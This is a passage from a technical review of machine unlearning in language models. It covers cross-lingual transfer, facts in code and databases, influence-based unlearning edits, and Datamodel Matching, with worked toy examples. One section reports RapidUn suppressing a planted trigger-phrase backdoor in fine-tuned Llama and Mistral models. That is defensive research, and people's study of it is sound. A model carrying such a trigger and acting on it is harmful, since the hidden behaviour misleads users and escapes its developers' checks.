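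Even that study had large exceptions. With one method, unlearning in Russian reduced the probability of the English answers to 20% of its earlier level, while unlearning in English reduced that of the Russian answers to 38%. Languages with similar grammar tended to affect each other more, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, so grammatical similarity explains at most about 16% of the variation. Some of the apparent transfer may be damage to the model. After unlearning in French, the model answered the French question about the prize by repeating fragments of the author's name.

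The same team found much broader transfer when unlearning national stereotypes. Training the model in English to choose "Unknown" over a stereotyped answer reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages. The model can learn a general habit of choosing "Unknown", which carries across languages more easily than the loss of a particular fact.

How forgetting is measured matters just as much. In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts in four languages and had the models unlearn them in the same four. They then tested the models in those languages and four others. The table shows the results for Gemma3-12B when they removed 1% of the profiles with LingTea, a method designed for multilingual unlearning.

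| Languages tested | Average probability of the right answer | Answers with the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The four used for training | 100% → 45% | 100% → 92% |
| Four others | 56% → 26% | 77% → 73% |

Measured by the probability of the right answer, the method removed more than half of the knowledge, and the effect transferred well. But the model still gave the right answer nearly as often as before, because an answer can become much less probable and still be the most likely one. The result differed in Qwen2.5-7B, where the same method reduced the share of right answers in the other languages from 43% to 18%.

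In some cases there was hardly any forgetting to transfer to other languages. Hwang and colleagues tuned every method to preserve most of the model's knowledge of the other profiles, and when 5% of profiles were to be unlearned, some methods left Gemma's answers entirely correct even in the training languages. Word matching can also miss surviving knowledge. One unlearned model replaced the English word "wolves" with the Spanish "lobos", so a search for the English answer would count the fact as forgotten.

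Pass-or-fail tests can also make a general failure to unlearn look like a failure to transfer between languages. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) found that most methods failed in languages other than the one used for unlearning, while one called UNLEARN often succeeded. UNLEARN finds the changes in the model's parameters that encode the target facts and subtracts them. Tables in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) show that the other methods failed the same test even when unlearning and testing were both in English, so their failure in other languages is not evidence about languages in particular.

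The test statistically compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set, and a p-value above 0.1 counts as success. After UNLEARN removed facts from Llama 3 in English, the p-value was 0.257 in English, 0.197 in Spanish and 0.174 in Hindi written in Latin letters, but 0.040 in Devanagari. After unlearning in Devanagari Hindi, it was 0.154 there and only 0.002 in English. The results depend on which language is used for unlearning, but a p-value measures how confidently one can tell two models apart, not how many facts remain. The difference between a fail at 0.09 and a pass at 0.11 also means little.

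The most useful measure of whether a fact has been removed follows that fact across languages. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model still gives a fact in one language after it has stopped giving it in another. With NPO, a common unlearning method, and 3% of the facts to unlearn, the average was 37% across the eight languages used in training. That is the rate for trying one other language, so someone who tried all seven would probably recover more.

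Unlearning in several languages helps. When Lizzo and Heck unlearned in every language but one, unlearning in the remaining language improved in every case compared with unlearning in a single language. A developer could translate the traced documents before unlearning and test the result in languages left out of the forget set. This would still cause the extra damage that Skow and colleagues found, and the developer couldn't be sure that the facts were gone from every language.

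### Facts in code, tables and databases

Code and structured data can also carry a fact past a search for sentences. A few examples show how.

A program might include a test that checks whether `birthplace("claude_monet")` returns "Paris". A keyword search for "Monet" would miss this test if it treats `claude_monet` as a single word. Code can also contain knowledge without describing it in words. For example, a program that multiplies a temperature by 1.8 and adds 32 contains the rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

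In a table, the heading "Born in Paris" may appear once above a list of forty painters. Software that cuts text into short pieces may separate the heading from the names. The 300-character limit that Oji and colleagues used would probably leave most of those names in pieces without the word "Paris".

JSON, a common format for exchanging data, stores information as labelled fields. A record might contain the field "name" with the value "Claude Monet" and, many lines later, the field "birthPlace" with the value "Paris". A search for sentences about Monet's birth might miss this record, though searching the whole record for both "Claude Monet" and "Paris" would find it.

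Knowledge-base dumps, which are complete copies of a database of facts, can be harder still. Wikidata, the database behind much of Wikipedia's structured information, uses the codes Q296 for Monet, P19 for place of birth and Q90 for Paris. A line with only these three codes states that Monet was born in Paris but contains neither name. A model would have to connect it with other lines that give the names, as with the two pages about Monet's baptism.

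Developers also turn such databases into ordinary training text. *StatLLaMA* (2026) describes a language model for statistics whose developers converted two databases of statistical concepts into standardized sentences, one for each triple of subject, relation and object. They also automatically added some sentences that reversed the relation. For Monet, a program like this would produce both "Claude Monet was born in Paris" and "Paris is the birthplace of Claude Monet". Deleting these sentences from the corpus would achieve little if the developer later ran the program again on the unchanged database.

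The same project's developers tried to extract triples from academic writing automatically, but long sentences and technical terms made the results too inaccurate and incomplete to use for training. A model developer who searched prose by converting it to triples with similar software would probably miss many statements of a hazardous fact. Removal is easier in structured data once the developer has found the right record, because they can delete exactly one field and regenerate all the text that depends on it.

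No one seems to have published an experiment that deletes the prose about a fact and keeps the structured copy, or the reverse, so it isn't known how much these copies matter. Oji and colleagues included code in their training data but edited only the Persian text. Yu and colleagues wrote some of their benchmark documents as software tests and others as tutorials, but didn't delete one kind and keep the other.

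Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with invented facts:

1. Write each fact as prose, a table row, a JSON record, a piece of code and a database entry that uses only codes, with the labels in a separate file.
2. Mix these documents into ordinary pretraining data, and train one model on all of them, one without the prose, one without the structured copies and one with neither. A fifth model should lose an equal amount of unrelated text, as in Oji and colleagues' control.
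3. Ask each model for the facts in ordinary questions, and also by having it complete code and JSON records.
4. Repeat the experiment with different numbers of copies, because a database entry may appear once in a real corpus while prose repeats the fact thousands of times.

The model trained on neither kind of document would show how well guessing works. If the model trained without the prose did no better than that on ordinary questions, developers could worry less about structured copies, at least for simple facts. If it did nearly as well as the model trained on everything, finding and removing only sentences would leave the fact largely intact. The model might also complete the JSON record but fail to answer the question, in which case an ordinary test would wrongly suggest that the fact was gone.

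## Unlearning updates computed from influence estimates

A developer who can't afford to retrain without the traced documents can try to calculate the parameters that retraining would produce and edit the model to match. The influence formula gives such an edit. Researchers also use influence estimates to choose which documents to unlearn and how strongly to unlearn each one.

In most of these experiments, the researchers took the forget set from a benchmark or planted it themselves. The results therefore show how well an update works when the developer already has the right documents, but they provide little evidence that tracing could have found those documents.

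### From a score to an edit

Without the query gradient, the influence formula gives the predicted change in the parameters instead of the change in an answer. To remove a whole forget set, the developer:

1. computes the gradient of each forget-set document at the finished parameters θ* and adds the gradients together;
2. multiplies the sum by the inverse curvature H⁻¹;
3. divides by N, the number of training documents, and adds the result to θ*.

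θ_new = θ* + (1/N) · H⁻¹ · Σ ∇L(z, θ*)

Suppose a toy model with two parameters scores "Paris" as a painter's birthplace. The score is θ₁ + θ₂ for Monet and θ₁ for other French painters. Each of ten training documents has a target score, and its loss is half the squared gap between that target and the model's score. Five documents are about other painters and have a target of 2. Five are about Monet and have targets of 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5, which average 7. Training therefore sets θ₁ to 2 and θ₂ to 5.

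The developer wants to remove the two documents with a target of 10. The model's score for Monet is 3 below that target, and both parameters contribute to it, so each document has the gradient (−3, −3). The sum is (−6, −6). Since θ₁ affects all ten documents and θ₂ only the five about Monet, the curvature matrix and its inverse, written row by row, are:

H = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] and H⁻¹ = [2, −2; −2, 4]

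Multiplying H⁻¹ by (−6, −6) gives (0, −12), and dividing by ten gives an edit of (0, −1.2). Monet's score falls from 7 to 5.8, and the other painters' score stays at 2. Retraining on the remaining eight documents would give scores of 5 and 2. The edit changes the right parameter, but by only 60% of the required amount, because the formula underestimates the effect of removing a large group.

In this example, using the curvature of the eight remaining documents and dividing by eight gives exactly the retrained model. This works because the loss is quadratic, which a language model's loss is not.

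Even the exact edit leaves Monet's score at 5, since three documents about him remain.

### What the approximations lose

Every practical method for large language models simplifies the curvature matrix, and many also restrict which parameters can change. The toy model shows how each simplification worsens the result. The last three rows use the curvature of all ten documents.

| Calculation | Edit to (θ₁, θ₂) | Monet's score | Other painters' score |
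|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (0, 0) | 7 | 2 |
| Retraining | (0, −2) | 5 | 2 |
| Full curvature, ten documents | (0, −1.2) | 5.8 | 2 |
| Full curvature, remaining eight | (0, −2) | 5 | 2 |
| Diagonal curvature | (−0.6, −1.2) | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Damping of 0.5 | (−0.24, −0.48) | 6.28 | 1.76 |
| Restricted adapter | (−0.48, −0.48) | 6.04 | 1.52 |

A diagonal approximation keeps each parameter's own curvature and ignores how parameters interact. As a result, the update here also lowers the score for every other painter, even though lowering θ₂ alone would be enough. Block approximations such as EK-FAC keep some interactions, typically those within a layer. They would avoid this mistake only if θ₁ and θ₂ were in the same block.

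Damping prevents huge steps in directions where the curvature is close to zero, but it produces a smaller edit, which in this case affects the other painters too.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the model's original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. At rank 8, the adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves a lot of memory, but the adapter may not be able to make the best edit. The table's adapter is an extreme case that can only change both parameters by the same amount.

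### Computing the update: LIBU

Kudelya and Shirnin (2025), in *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used this kind of edit in a competition on unlearning sensitive content. The organisers provided OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to memorise invented creative writing, invented biographies containing personal details, and real documents from OLMo's training data. They also supplied the forget and retain sets, so nobody had to trace anything. The method, called LIBU, works as follows:

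1. Compute gradients on the retain set, square them, and average the squares for each parameter. These averages, the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, stand in for the curvature.
2. Add a small damping constant and take the reciprocal. Parameters that matter a lot to the retain set get a small multiplier.
3. Average the gradients on the forget set, apply the multipliers and a learning rate, and change the adapter's weights by the result.
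4. Continue unlearning with Sophia, an optimizer that takes smaller steps where it estimates high curvature and caps the size of each step.

The stated aim is to raise the loss on the forget set, but the published formula for step 3 subtracts the gradient of that loss. This would make the model better at the forget set unless the sign of the loss had been reversed first.

The competition's overall score is the average of a task score, accuracy on the MMLU exam, and the result of a membership inference test, which checks whether an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data. The task score is the harmonic mean of twelve measures of forgetting and retention, so it is zero if any of them is zero. LIBU's best setting had a task score of 0.28, compared with 0.02 for NPO and 0 for gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. LIBU also scored 48.3% on MMLU, while NPO scored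 46.3% and gradient ascent scored 26.9%, close to guessing. A more aggressive setting reduced LIBU's MMLU accuracy to 35.4%, below the competition's minimum of 37.1%.

However, all three LIBU settings scored 0 out of 1, the worst possible score, on the membership inference test, which is the competition's most direct test of whether the data's influence is gone. Gradient ascent scored 0.91, but only by ruining the model, and its exam accuracy fell far below the minimum. The 0.91 still gave it a higher overall score than LIBU's best setting (0.39 against 0.25). Kudelya and Shirnin didn't test the two phases separately, so it isn't clear how much of the result came from the influence-based edit and how much from Sophia.

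### Weighting the examples: GUARD and RapidUn

Influence can also guide an ordinary unlearning method by giving some examples more weight than others. Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, do this to protect the retain set:

1. Compute the average gradient over the retain set.
2. For each forget example i, take the inner product of its gradient with that average. Call it aᵢ. A high value means that unlearning the example would also harm the retain set.
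3. Give the example the weight n · exp(−aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−aⱼ/τ), where n is the number of forget examples. The weights average 1, and a smaller τ makes them more unequal.
4. Run an existing unlearning method with these weights on the forget examples' losses.

For example, if τ is 0.03 and two forget examples have scores of 0 and 0.03, their weights are 1.46 and 0.54. Although the score leaves out the inverse curvature, Niu and colleagues prove that it is proportional to the usual influence estimate, apart from an error that can grow as the curvature varies more between directions.

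The GUARD paper reports tests of its method with LLaMA-2-7B on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The forget set is 10% of TOFU's questions. The table shows how closely the wording of the model's answers matched that of the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. The previous section describes the GradDiff and RMU methods.

| Method | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 98.5 |
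| Gradient ascent | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gradient ascent with GUARD | 22.4 | 2.1 |
| GradDiff | 47.2 | 0.4 |
| GradDiff with GUARD | 60.3 | 1.0 |
| NPO | 78.5 | 35.2 |
| NPO with GUARD | 89.3 | 33.8 |
| RMU | 84.5 | 33.5 |

GUARD reduces the damage to other knowledge. With NPO, it roughly halves the drop on the retain set while forgetting slightly more. It kept most of this benefit with scores computed from only a fifth of the retain set, which matters because a developer could never compute them from a whole pretraining corpus.

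GUARD's weighting could be a problem for hazardous knowledge, because it unlearns examples less the more they have in common with what the developer wants to keep. A dangerous synthesis step that closely resembles ordinary chemistry would get a low weight, even though it may be the step that most needs to be removed. Average scores over a forget set could hide a failure to remove it.

Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, weight both the forget set and the retain set:

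1. Estimate how much every forget and retain example influences every other one, in both directions.
2. Score each forget example by its average influence on the forget set minus its average influence on the retain set. Score each retain example the other way round.
3. Convert the scores to weights that average 1, limiting extreme values.
4. Train a low-rank adapter to raise the weighted loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set.

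The main test was removing a planted fault rather than a fact. Of the 7,991 fine-tuning examples, 799 paired a trigger phrase with an irrelevant science-fiction answer. About 40 of these known examples formed the forget set, and three times as many clean ones formed the retain set. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. LoReUn weights examples by their loss instead of their influence. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

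| Method | Fault appears, known triggers | Fault appears, new triggers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 84.4% | 46.2% | 50.5 |
| Equal weights | 25.3% | 13.2% | 45.3 |
| LoReUn | 21.4% | 12.5% | 44.9 |
| RapidUn | 15.3% | 9.6% | 44.6 |
| Retraining without any planted examples | 5.0% | 4.5% | 30.6 |

Most of the improvement over equal weights came from influence within each set, which alone brought the rate for known triggers down to 16.3%. Adding influence between the two sets lowered it by another percentage point. In Mistral-7B, RapidUn reduced the rate from 62.5% to 22.4%, compared with 3.0% for retraining. On a larger dataset of 57,000 examples, RapidUn took about eight minutes instead of the ten hours needed for retraining, but it lowered the rate by only 29 percentage points, compared with 97 for retraining.

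RapidUn nevertheless suppressed the fault by raising the loss on 40 of the examples that taught it. Deleting those 40 probably wouldn't have worked, because a model retrained without them would still have learned the fault from the other 759. This kind of unlearning may therefore not need a complete trace, but it also doesn't reproduce the effect of removing the documents, and the knowledge may still be recoverable. Zhao and colleagues state that their experiments don't establish that the method removes hazardous knowledge.

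### Measuring influence by unlearning

Unlearning can also be a way to measure influence. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) proposes UnTrac, which raises a trained model's loss on one training dataset by gradient ascent and measures how much the loss rises on a test dataset. It repeats this for each of the other training datasets, starting from the original model every time.

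Unlearning with a single small step gives approximately a familiar attribution score. A plain gradient step gives the inner product of the training and test gradients, while a Newton step, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse curvature, gives the influence estimate. UnTrac takes many steps, so it can capture changes that a linear estimate misses. A variant, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test set and measures the loss on each training dataset, so it needs only one unlearning run however many datasets there are.

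Isonuma and Titov tested both methods on a model with 125 million parameters, pretrained on eight datasets. They retrained it without each dataset in turn, for the same number of steps, and compared the estimated and actual effects on tests of toxic language, gender bias and false answers. With datasets of equal size, the correlations between estimated and actual effects on the three tests were 0.42, 0.74 and 0.31 for UnTrac, and 0.37, 0.81 and 0.58 for UnTrac-Inv. The better of two versions of the influence formula had correlations of −0.07, 0.56 and 0.25.

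These results favour unlearning over a one-step estimate, but the advantage depends on the settings. With plain gradient ascent instead of the Adam optimizer, UnTrac's correlation on toxic language was −0.15. The researchers had chosen their settings on that test, so the correlation of 0.42 there may be optimistic. With only eight datasets, any correlation is also uncertain.

The correlations also suggest that unlearning a dataset is a poor approximation of training without it. If the two had the same effects, the correlations should be close to 1, apart from noise in the training runs.

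Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) considered retraining Llama-2-7B impractical, so in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* they used unlearning to study the effects of 48 datasets on the model. Unlearning Wikipedia's mathematics pages raised the model's perplexity from 5.6 to 28.1 on mathematics and from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics, but only from 5.4 to 6.1 on history. The model's knowledge of physics may have depended on those mathematics pages, but the update may also have damaged related knowledge that retraining without them would have left intact.

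Unlearning stopped when the model predicted the mathematics pages as poorly as the original model predicted shuffled fragments of them. This rule probably removes too much knowledge. A model never trained on the pages would still have learned English grammar and a good deal of mathematics from other text, so it should predict the pages much better than scrambled text.

### Unlearning what tracing finds

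Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, did use tracing to choose the forget set. They studied abilities rather than facts, using the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 and its pretraining data:

1. They classified web documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 groups, or bins, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each. The sample had 5.7 million documents.
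2. They used TrackStar to score every sampled document for its influence on four multiple-choice benchmarks, and averaged the scores in each bin.
3. For each topic and benchmark, they took the 200 highest-scoring documents as the forget set. As a control, they took random documents from the same topic.
4. They unlearned each set through a rank-8 adapter, using an update that gives the forget and retain gradients equal length. They stopped by the shuffled-text rule, or earlier if general exam performance fell too far.
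5. They compared the loss of accuracy after unlearning traced documents with the loss after unlearning random ones, over 24 topics and three runs each.

The bin with the highest average score for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, was customer-support text about literature. The other three benchmarks relied more on documentation and similar material.

The table gives the median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning traced documents instead of random ones. A negative number means that unlearning the random documents lowered accuracy more.

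| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Extra loss, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Matlin and colleagues call this "partial causal validation", partly because only SocialIQA gave a clear result. The SocialIQA effect is also less certain than the headline p-value of about 0.00001 suggests, because the test behind it pools all 72 comparisons even though the three runs on each topic are closely related. A test on the 24 topic averages gives a p-value of 0.022, which is still significant.

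Another reason is that the experiment doesn't directly test the map of 576 bins. It compares documents within a topic, so it checks the ranking of documents rather than topics, and it ignores formats. When Matlin and colleagues instead targeted the topic with the highest score for each benchmark, the results were mixed. The "Industrial" topic scored highest for both MMLU benchmarks, but unlearning its documents did little damage to performance on either. They conclude that attribution scores are imperfect predictors of how much harm unlearning will do.

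Unlearning can also damage a model regardless of what the forget set contains. In separate runs, forgetting random documents from the whole corpus often did about as much harm as forgetting documents from a single topic. The method tests whether groups of documents matter, but it doesn't identify which individual documents caused an ability or how.

The size of the random control sets is also unclear. The June version of the paper describes the traced and random sets as equal in size, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, lists 200 traced documents and 1,000 random ones. If the random sets were larger, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tracing from the effect of size. In August, Matlin and colleagues reported that the selective damage also appeared in two other models trained on different open datasets, although different kinds of text mattered in each.

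Like the tail-patch test, this test should have favoured tracing, because unlearning documents whose gradients align with the benchmark's is almost bound to do some damage, whether or not the model learned the ability from them. Surprisingly, the unlearning had little or no effect on three of the four benchmarks.

This procedure would be harder to apply to a single fact, because the gradient of one question about Monet is noisier than the average gradient over a benchmark's thousands of questions. The developer would also have to search the whole corpus, not a sample. Computing the gradients for 5.7 million documents took about 20,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate per document, all 1.26 billion unique documents in the corpus would take more than four million GPU-hours.

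## Unlearning by matching datamodel predictions

The edits in the previous section set a model's parameters directly to the values that a formula predicts retraining would produce. Georgiev and colleagues' method, Datamodel Matching, instead predicts the retrained model's outputs, then fine-tunes the existing model to match them. On image classifiers, it came close to the results of retraining. But if many documents state a fact, the predicted output may still be the right answer.

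### Missing targets

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set step by step but has no rule for when to stop. Successful unlearning would bring each document's loss to the value it would have in a model retrained without the forget set, but the developer doesn't know that value. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing-targets problem.

Suppose a forget set contains three of the many pages that give Monet's birthplace, along with the only page that gives an obscure painter's. A model retrained without these pages would still produce Monet's birthplace, so unlearning should barely raise the loss on his pages but raise it a lot on the other painter's. Stopping unlearning too early leaves the obscure fact in the model, while stopping too late makes the model worse at producing Monet's birthplace than retraining would.

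Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, found that examples are unlearned at different rates. In one test, they fine-tuned the language model PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones: 100 random strings, 100 private details such as a person's salary, and 100 false answers to simple questions. They then unlearned one group at a time and checked whether an attacker could tell the unlearned examples from ones the model had never seen. With one method, the random strings were hardest to tell apart after two passes of unlearning, then quickly became easier again. The private details and false answers slowly became harder to tell apart throughout, but the attacker was still right at least 80% of the time.

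For some forget sets, unlearning should hardly raise the loss. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) considers forget sets chosen at random. A model retrained without these examples has never seen them, so it should do about as well on them as on any other new examples. If there are n of them, the probability that its accuracy on them differs from its general accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For 1,000 examples and a difference of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3%. A method that makes the model fail on these examples therefore moves it away from the retrained model.

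They also derive exact solutions for a simplified logistic regression. The solutions imply that if a feature is equally common in the forget set and the retain set, retraining leaves its weight unchanged. Raising the average loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set would drive that weight to zero, so in this case doing nothing is better than any amount of unlearning. A language model is far more complicated, but a fact that is as common in the remaining documents as in the deleted ones presents much the same problem.

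In experiments with image classifiers, gradient ascent usually either broke the model or barely changed it. Some runs seemed to unlearn ten random images successfully, but a developer would have needed the final scores to choose the right learning rate and stopping point.

### The linear datamodel

A datamodel can supply the missing targets. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, showed that a simple sum often works well. For a question x and a training set S′ drawn from the full data, the predicted output is:

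β₀(x) + Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the examples i in S′

The weight βᵢ(x) is how much including example i adds to the output for x. The output is usually the margin, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its highest score for any wrong one. The margin is positive when the right answer has the highest score. If only two answers are plausible, a margin of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of the right one, and a margin of 4.0 corresponds to 98%.

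As described earlier, researchers fit the weights to the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data, often halves. If the models trained on subsets S₁ to Sₘ have margins y₁ to yₘ on x, the fitted weights are the ones that minimise:

(1/m) · Σⱼ (β₀ + Σ βᵢ − yⱼ)² + λ · Σ |βᵢ|, where the inner sum of βᵢ covers the examples in Sⱼ

The last term sets many weights to zero, on the assumption that most training examples don't matter to any one question. The same trained models work for every question, so each new question requires only another regression.

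Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation of over 0.99 with the true margins, averaged over repeated training runs. Unlearning requires harder predictions, because the forget set is a particular group of examples. When they removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, the predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.96.

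They also used the datamodels to find small groups of training images whose removal would make the network misclassify a given test image. For about half of the test images they tried, removing 250 training images (0.5% of the data) or fewer was enough. A classifier's answer can evidently depend on a small group of examples, so this setting is much easier than one where ten thousand documents state a person's birthplace.

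### Datamodel Matching

With the weights in hand, unlearning takes three steps:

1. Choose the examples to fine-tune on, namely the whole forget set and a sample of the retain set.
2. For each of these examples, take the model's current output and subtract the weights of all the forget-set examples. The result is the target: h(x) = f(x) − Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the forget set.
3. Fine-tune the model to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and these targets.

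Suppose the model's margin for "Paris" as Monet's birthplace is 4.0, and the forget set contains three documents with weights of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The weights add up to 2.5, so the target margin is 1.5. If the only plausible alternative is Le Havre, the probability of "Paris" should fall from 98% to 82%.

The target is still positive, so the model should still answer "Paris". This is correct after removing these three documents, because the rest of the training data also supports that answer. Gradient ascent that continued until the model answered "Le Havre" would have removed more than the three documents contributed.

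For the obscure painter, suppose the margin is also 4.0 but the only page about his birthplace has a weight of 5.5. The target margin is then −1.5, so the model should now get the answer wrong. Datamodel Matching can train the model toward both targets in the same round of fine-tuning. But a developer who wants the model to stop naming Monet's birthplace would have to find the documents that account for the remaining margin of 1.5, or set a lower target and no longer try to imitate a retrained model.

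The developer could also skip step 3 and report the predicted output instead of the model's own. Georgiev and colleagues found that this works well on images, but it requires a new datamodel for every question. It also leaves the original model unchanged, which may not satisfy a privacy request.

### Tests on image classifiers

The method can fail because the targets are wrong or because fine-tuning can't make the model match them. To test the fine-tuning alone, Georgiev and colleagues used as targets the outputs of models they had retrained without the forget set. They call this oracle matching. It has no practical use by itself, since anyone who has the retrained model doesn't need to imitate it.

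The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Living-17, a set of animal photographs from ImageNet. Some forget sets were chosen at random, and others contained related images, such as dogs facing in a similar direction.

They measured success by the KL divergence of margins, or KLoM. For each image, they recorded the margins of 100 models retrained without the forget set and of 100 unlearned models, then sorted both groups of margins into 20 bins. If p is the share of retrained models in a bin and q the share of unlearned ones, then:

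KLoM = Σ p · ln(p/q), summed over the bins

A score of 0 means the two groups have the same distribution, and the maximum is about 12 because of how empty bins are handled. They reported the 95th percentile separately for forgotten, retained and new images, because the average can look good even when many images are handled badly.

KLoM corrects a weakness of membership inference tests. A model that gives the same output for everything can pass such a test perfectly, because its outputs for forgotten and unseen examples don't differ. Gradient ascent got a high membership score this way in the unlearning competition described earlier, while ruining the model. The ruined model would do badly on KLoM because its margins would be very different from a retrained model's.

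Oracle matching came close to full retraining for all three kinds of image, with less than 5% of the compute. Training a new model to the same quality on the forget set took more than 60% of the compute of a full retraining. The fine-tuning needed only a sample of the retain set equal to about 4% of the full dataset.

Replacing the true outputs with datamodel predictions worked nearly as well, and Datamodel Matching outperformed all the earlier gradient-based methods tested. It also kept the classifier accurate. On one forget set of 500 images, accuracy on new images was 89.9% after Datamodel Matching and 88.5% after retraining. At the setting that gave its best forgetting score, gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 10.9%, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes.

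The match was worse for some retained images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning partly reverses the original training's overfitting to those images, whereas a retrained model would overfit to them again.

A test on linear regression shows why the fine-tuning data has to include the forget set. The model had 400 parameters and 100 training examples, five of which were to be forgotten. Matching the retrained model's outputs on only the other 95 examples made almost no progress, because less than 0.01% of the required change was in directions those examples could affect. A developer therefore has to keep the documents to be forgotten until the unlearning is finished.

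### What the datamodels cost

The figure of less than 5% doesn't include the compute needed to fit the datamodels. For the main results, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models on random halves of the data, which takes roughly as much compute as 10,000 full training runs. They found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, but that still takes about as much as 500 full runs.

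They treat computing the datamodels as a one-time step, because the same datamodels can serve many forget sets. If each request saves 95% of the compute for a retraining, a developer would recover the initial compute after about 530 requests. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues raise concerns about how well the method scales when all of its compute is counted. This version is therefore infeasible for large language models.

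Estimating the weights with TRAK, using 300 saved models, takes about a thousandth of the compute. The resulting unlearned models matched retrained models less closely, but still did better than the earlier methods with the same amount of fine-tuning. However, TRAK's original scoring did very badly at finding statements of facts in a large corpus, so its success on images may not carry over to text.

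### Forget sets of related examples

In the image experiments, the largest weight in a training example's datamodel usually belonged to the example itself. This weight measures how much training on the example helped the model classify it. Georgiev and colleagues tested whether a developer could ignore all the other weights, which would make the targets much easier to compute.

This made no difference for random forget sets, because two random images are usually only slightly related. It made the targets noticeably worse for related images, and rescaling the remaining weights didn't correct them.

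The same would apply to related documents. Suppose the question in the earlier example comes from the first of the three documents about Monet. If the developer subtracts only that document's weight, the target is 4.0 − 1.2 = 2.8 instead of 1.5, because the calculation leaves out the other two documents' effect on the model. Traced documents are always related in this way, because the developer selects them for supporting the same fact.

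Georgiev and colleagues describe these effects of one example on another as interactions. But the datamodel is a simple sum, with no term for the joint effect of removing several documents. In the toy model of redundancy, each of 50 documents has a 10% chance of teaching the model a fact, and a datamodel fitted to random halves of the data gives each document a weight of about 0.8 percentage points of recall. The table shows how much the missing term can matter by comparing the resulting targets with the true effect of retraining.

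| Documents deleted | Datamodel's target | Recall after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| 25 | 79.2% | 92.8% |
| 40 | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| 45 | 63.0% | 41.0% |
| 50 | 59.0% | 0% |

The weights fit a typical random half of the training data, which contains about 25 of the 50 documents. They are too large when most of the documents remain and too small when almost none do. If the developer deleted all 50, Datamodel Matching would train the model to state the fact 59% of the time, though a model retrained without them would never have learned it.

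Margins may behave more linearly than recall, so the errors could be smaller in practice. The errors would also change with the size of the random subsets. Ilyas and colleagues found that the subset size used to fit a datamodel affected which kinds of deletion it predicted best.

*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a group of training images influenced an image generator. It unlearns the whole group and measures how much worse the model then fits a given picture, instead of adding up the images' individual effects. This doesn't solve the missing-targets problem, because the estimate comes from unlearning.

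### From image labels to text

Georgiev and colleagues tested only classifiers with few classes and left language modelling to future work, warning that a direct extension would require a lot of compute. A CIFAR-10 classifier produces ten scores per image, while a language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a passage of 100 tokens has ten million scores, each needing its own datamodel. A developer could limit the calculation to the correct token and a few alternatives, but fine-tuning would then have no targets for the other tokens. KLoM would also be impractical, because it requires a hundred retrained models.

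In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested oracle matching on small language models. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, and the difference between the two models' outputs fell almost to zero.

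Although the fine-tuned bilingual model matched the oracle's outputs, it learned Korean much faster than the oracle when Lee and colleagues trained both on it again. A third model, trained from random parameters to match the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept some of its Korean in its parameters. A similar experiment with multiplication and division had the same result. These experiments tested broad abilities rather than single facts. But better datamodels would not have solved the problem, because the targets were already a retrained model's true outputs.

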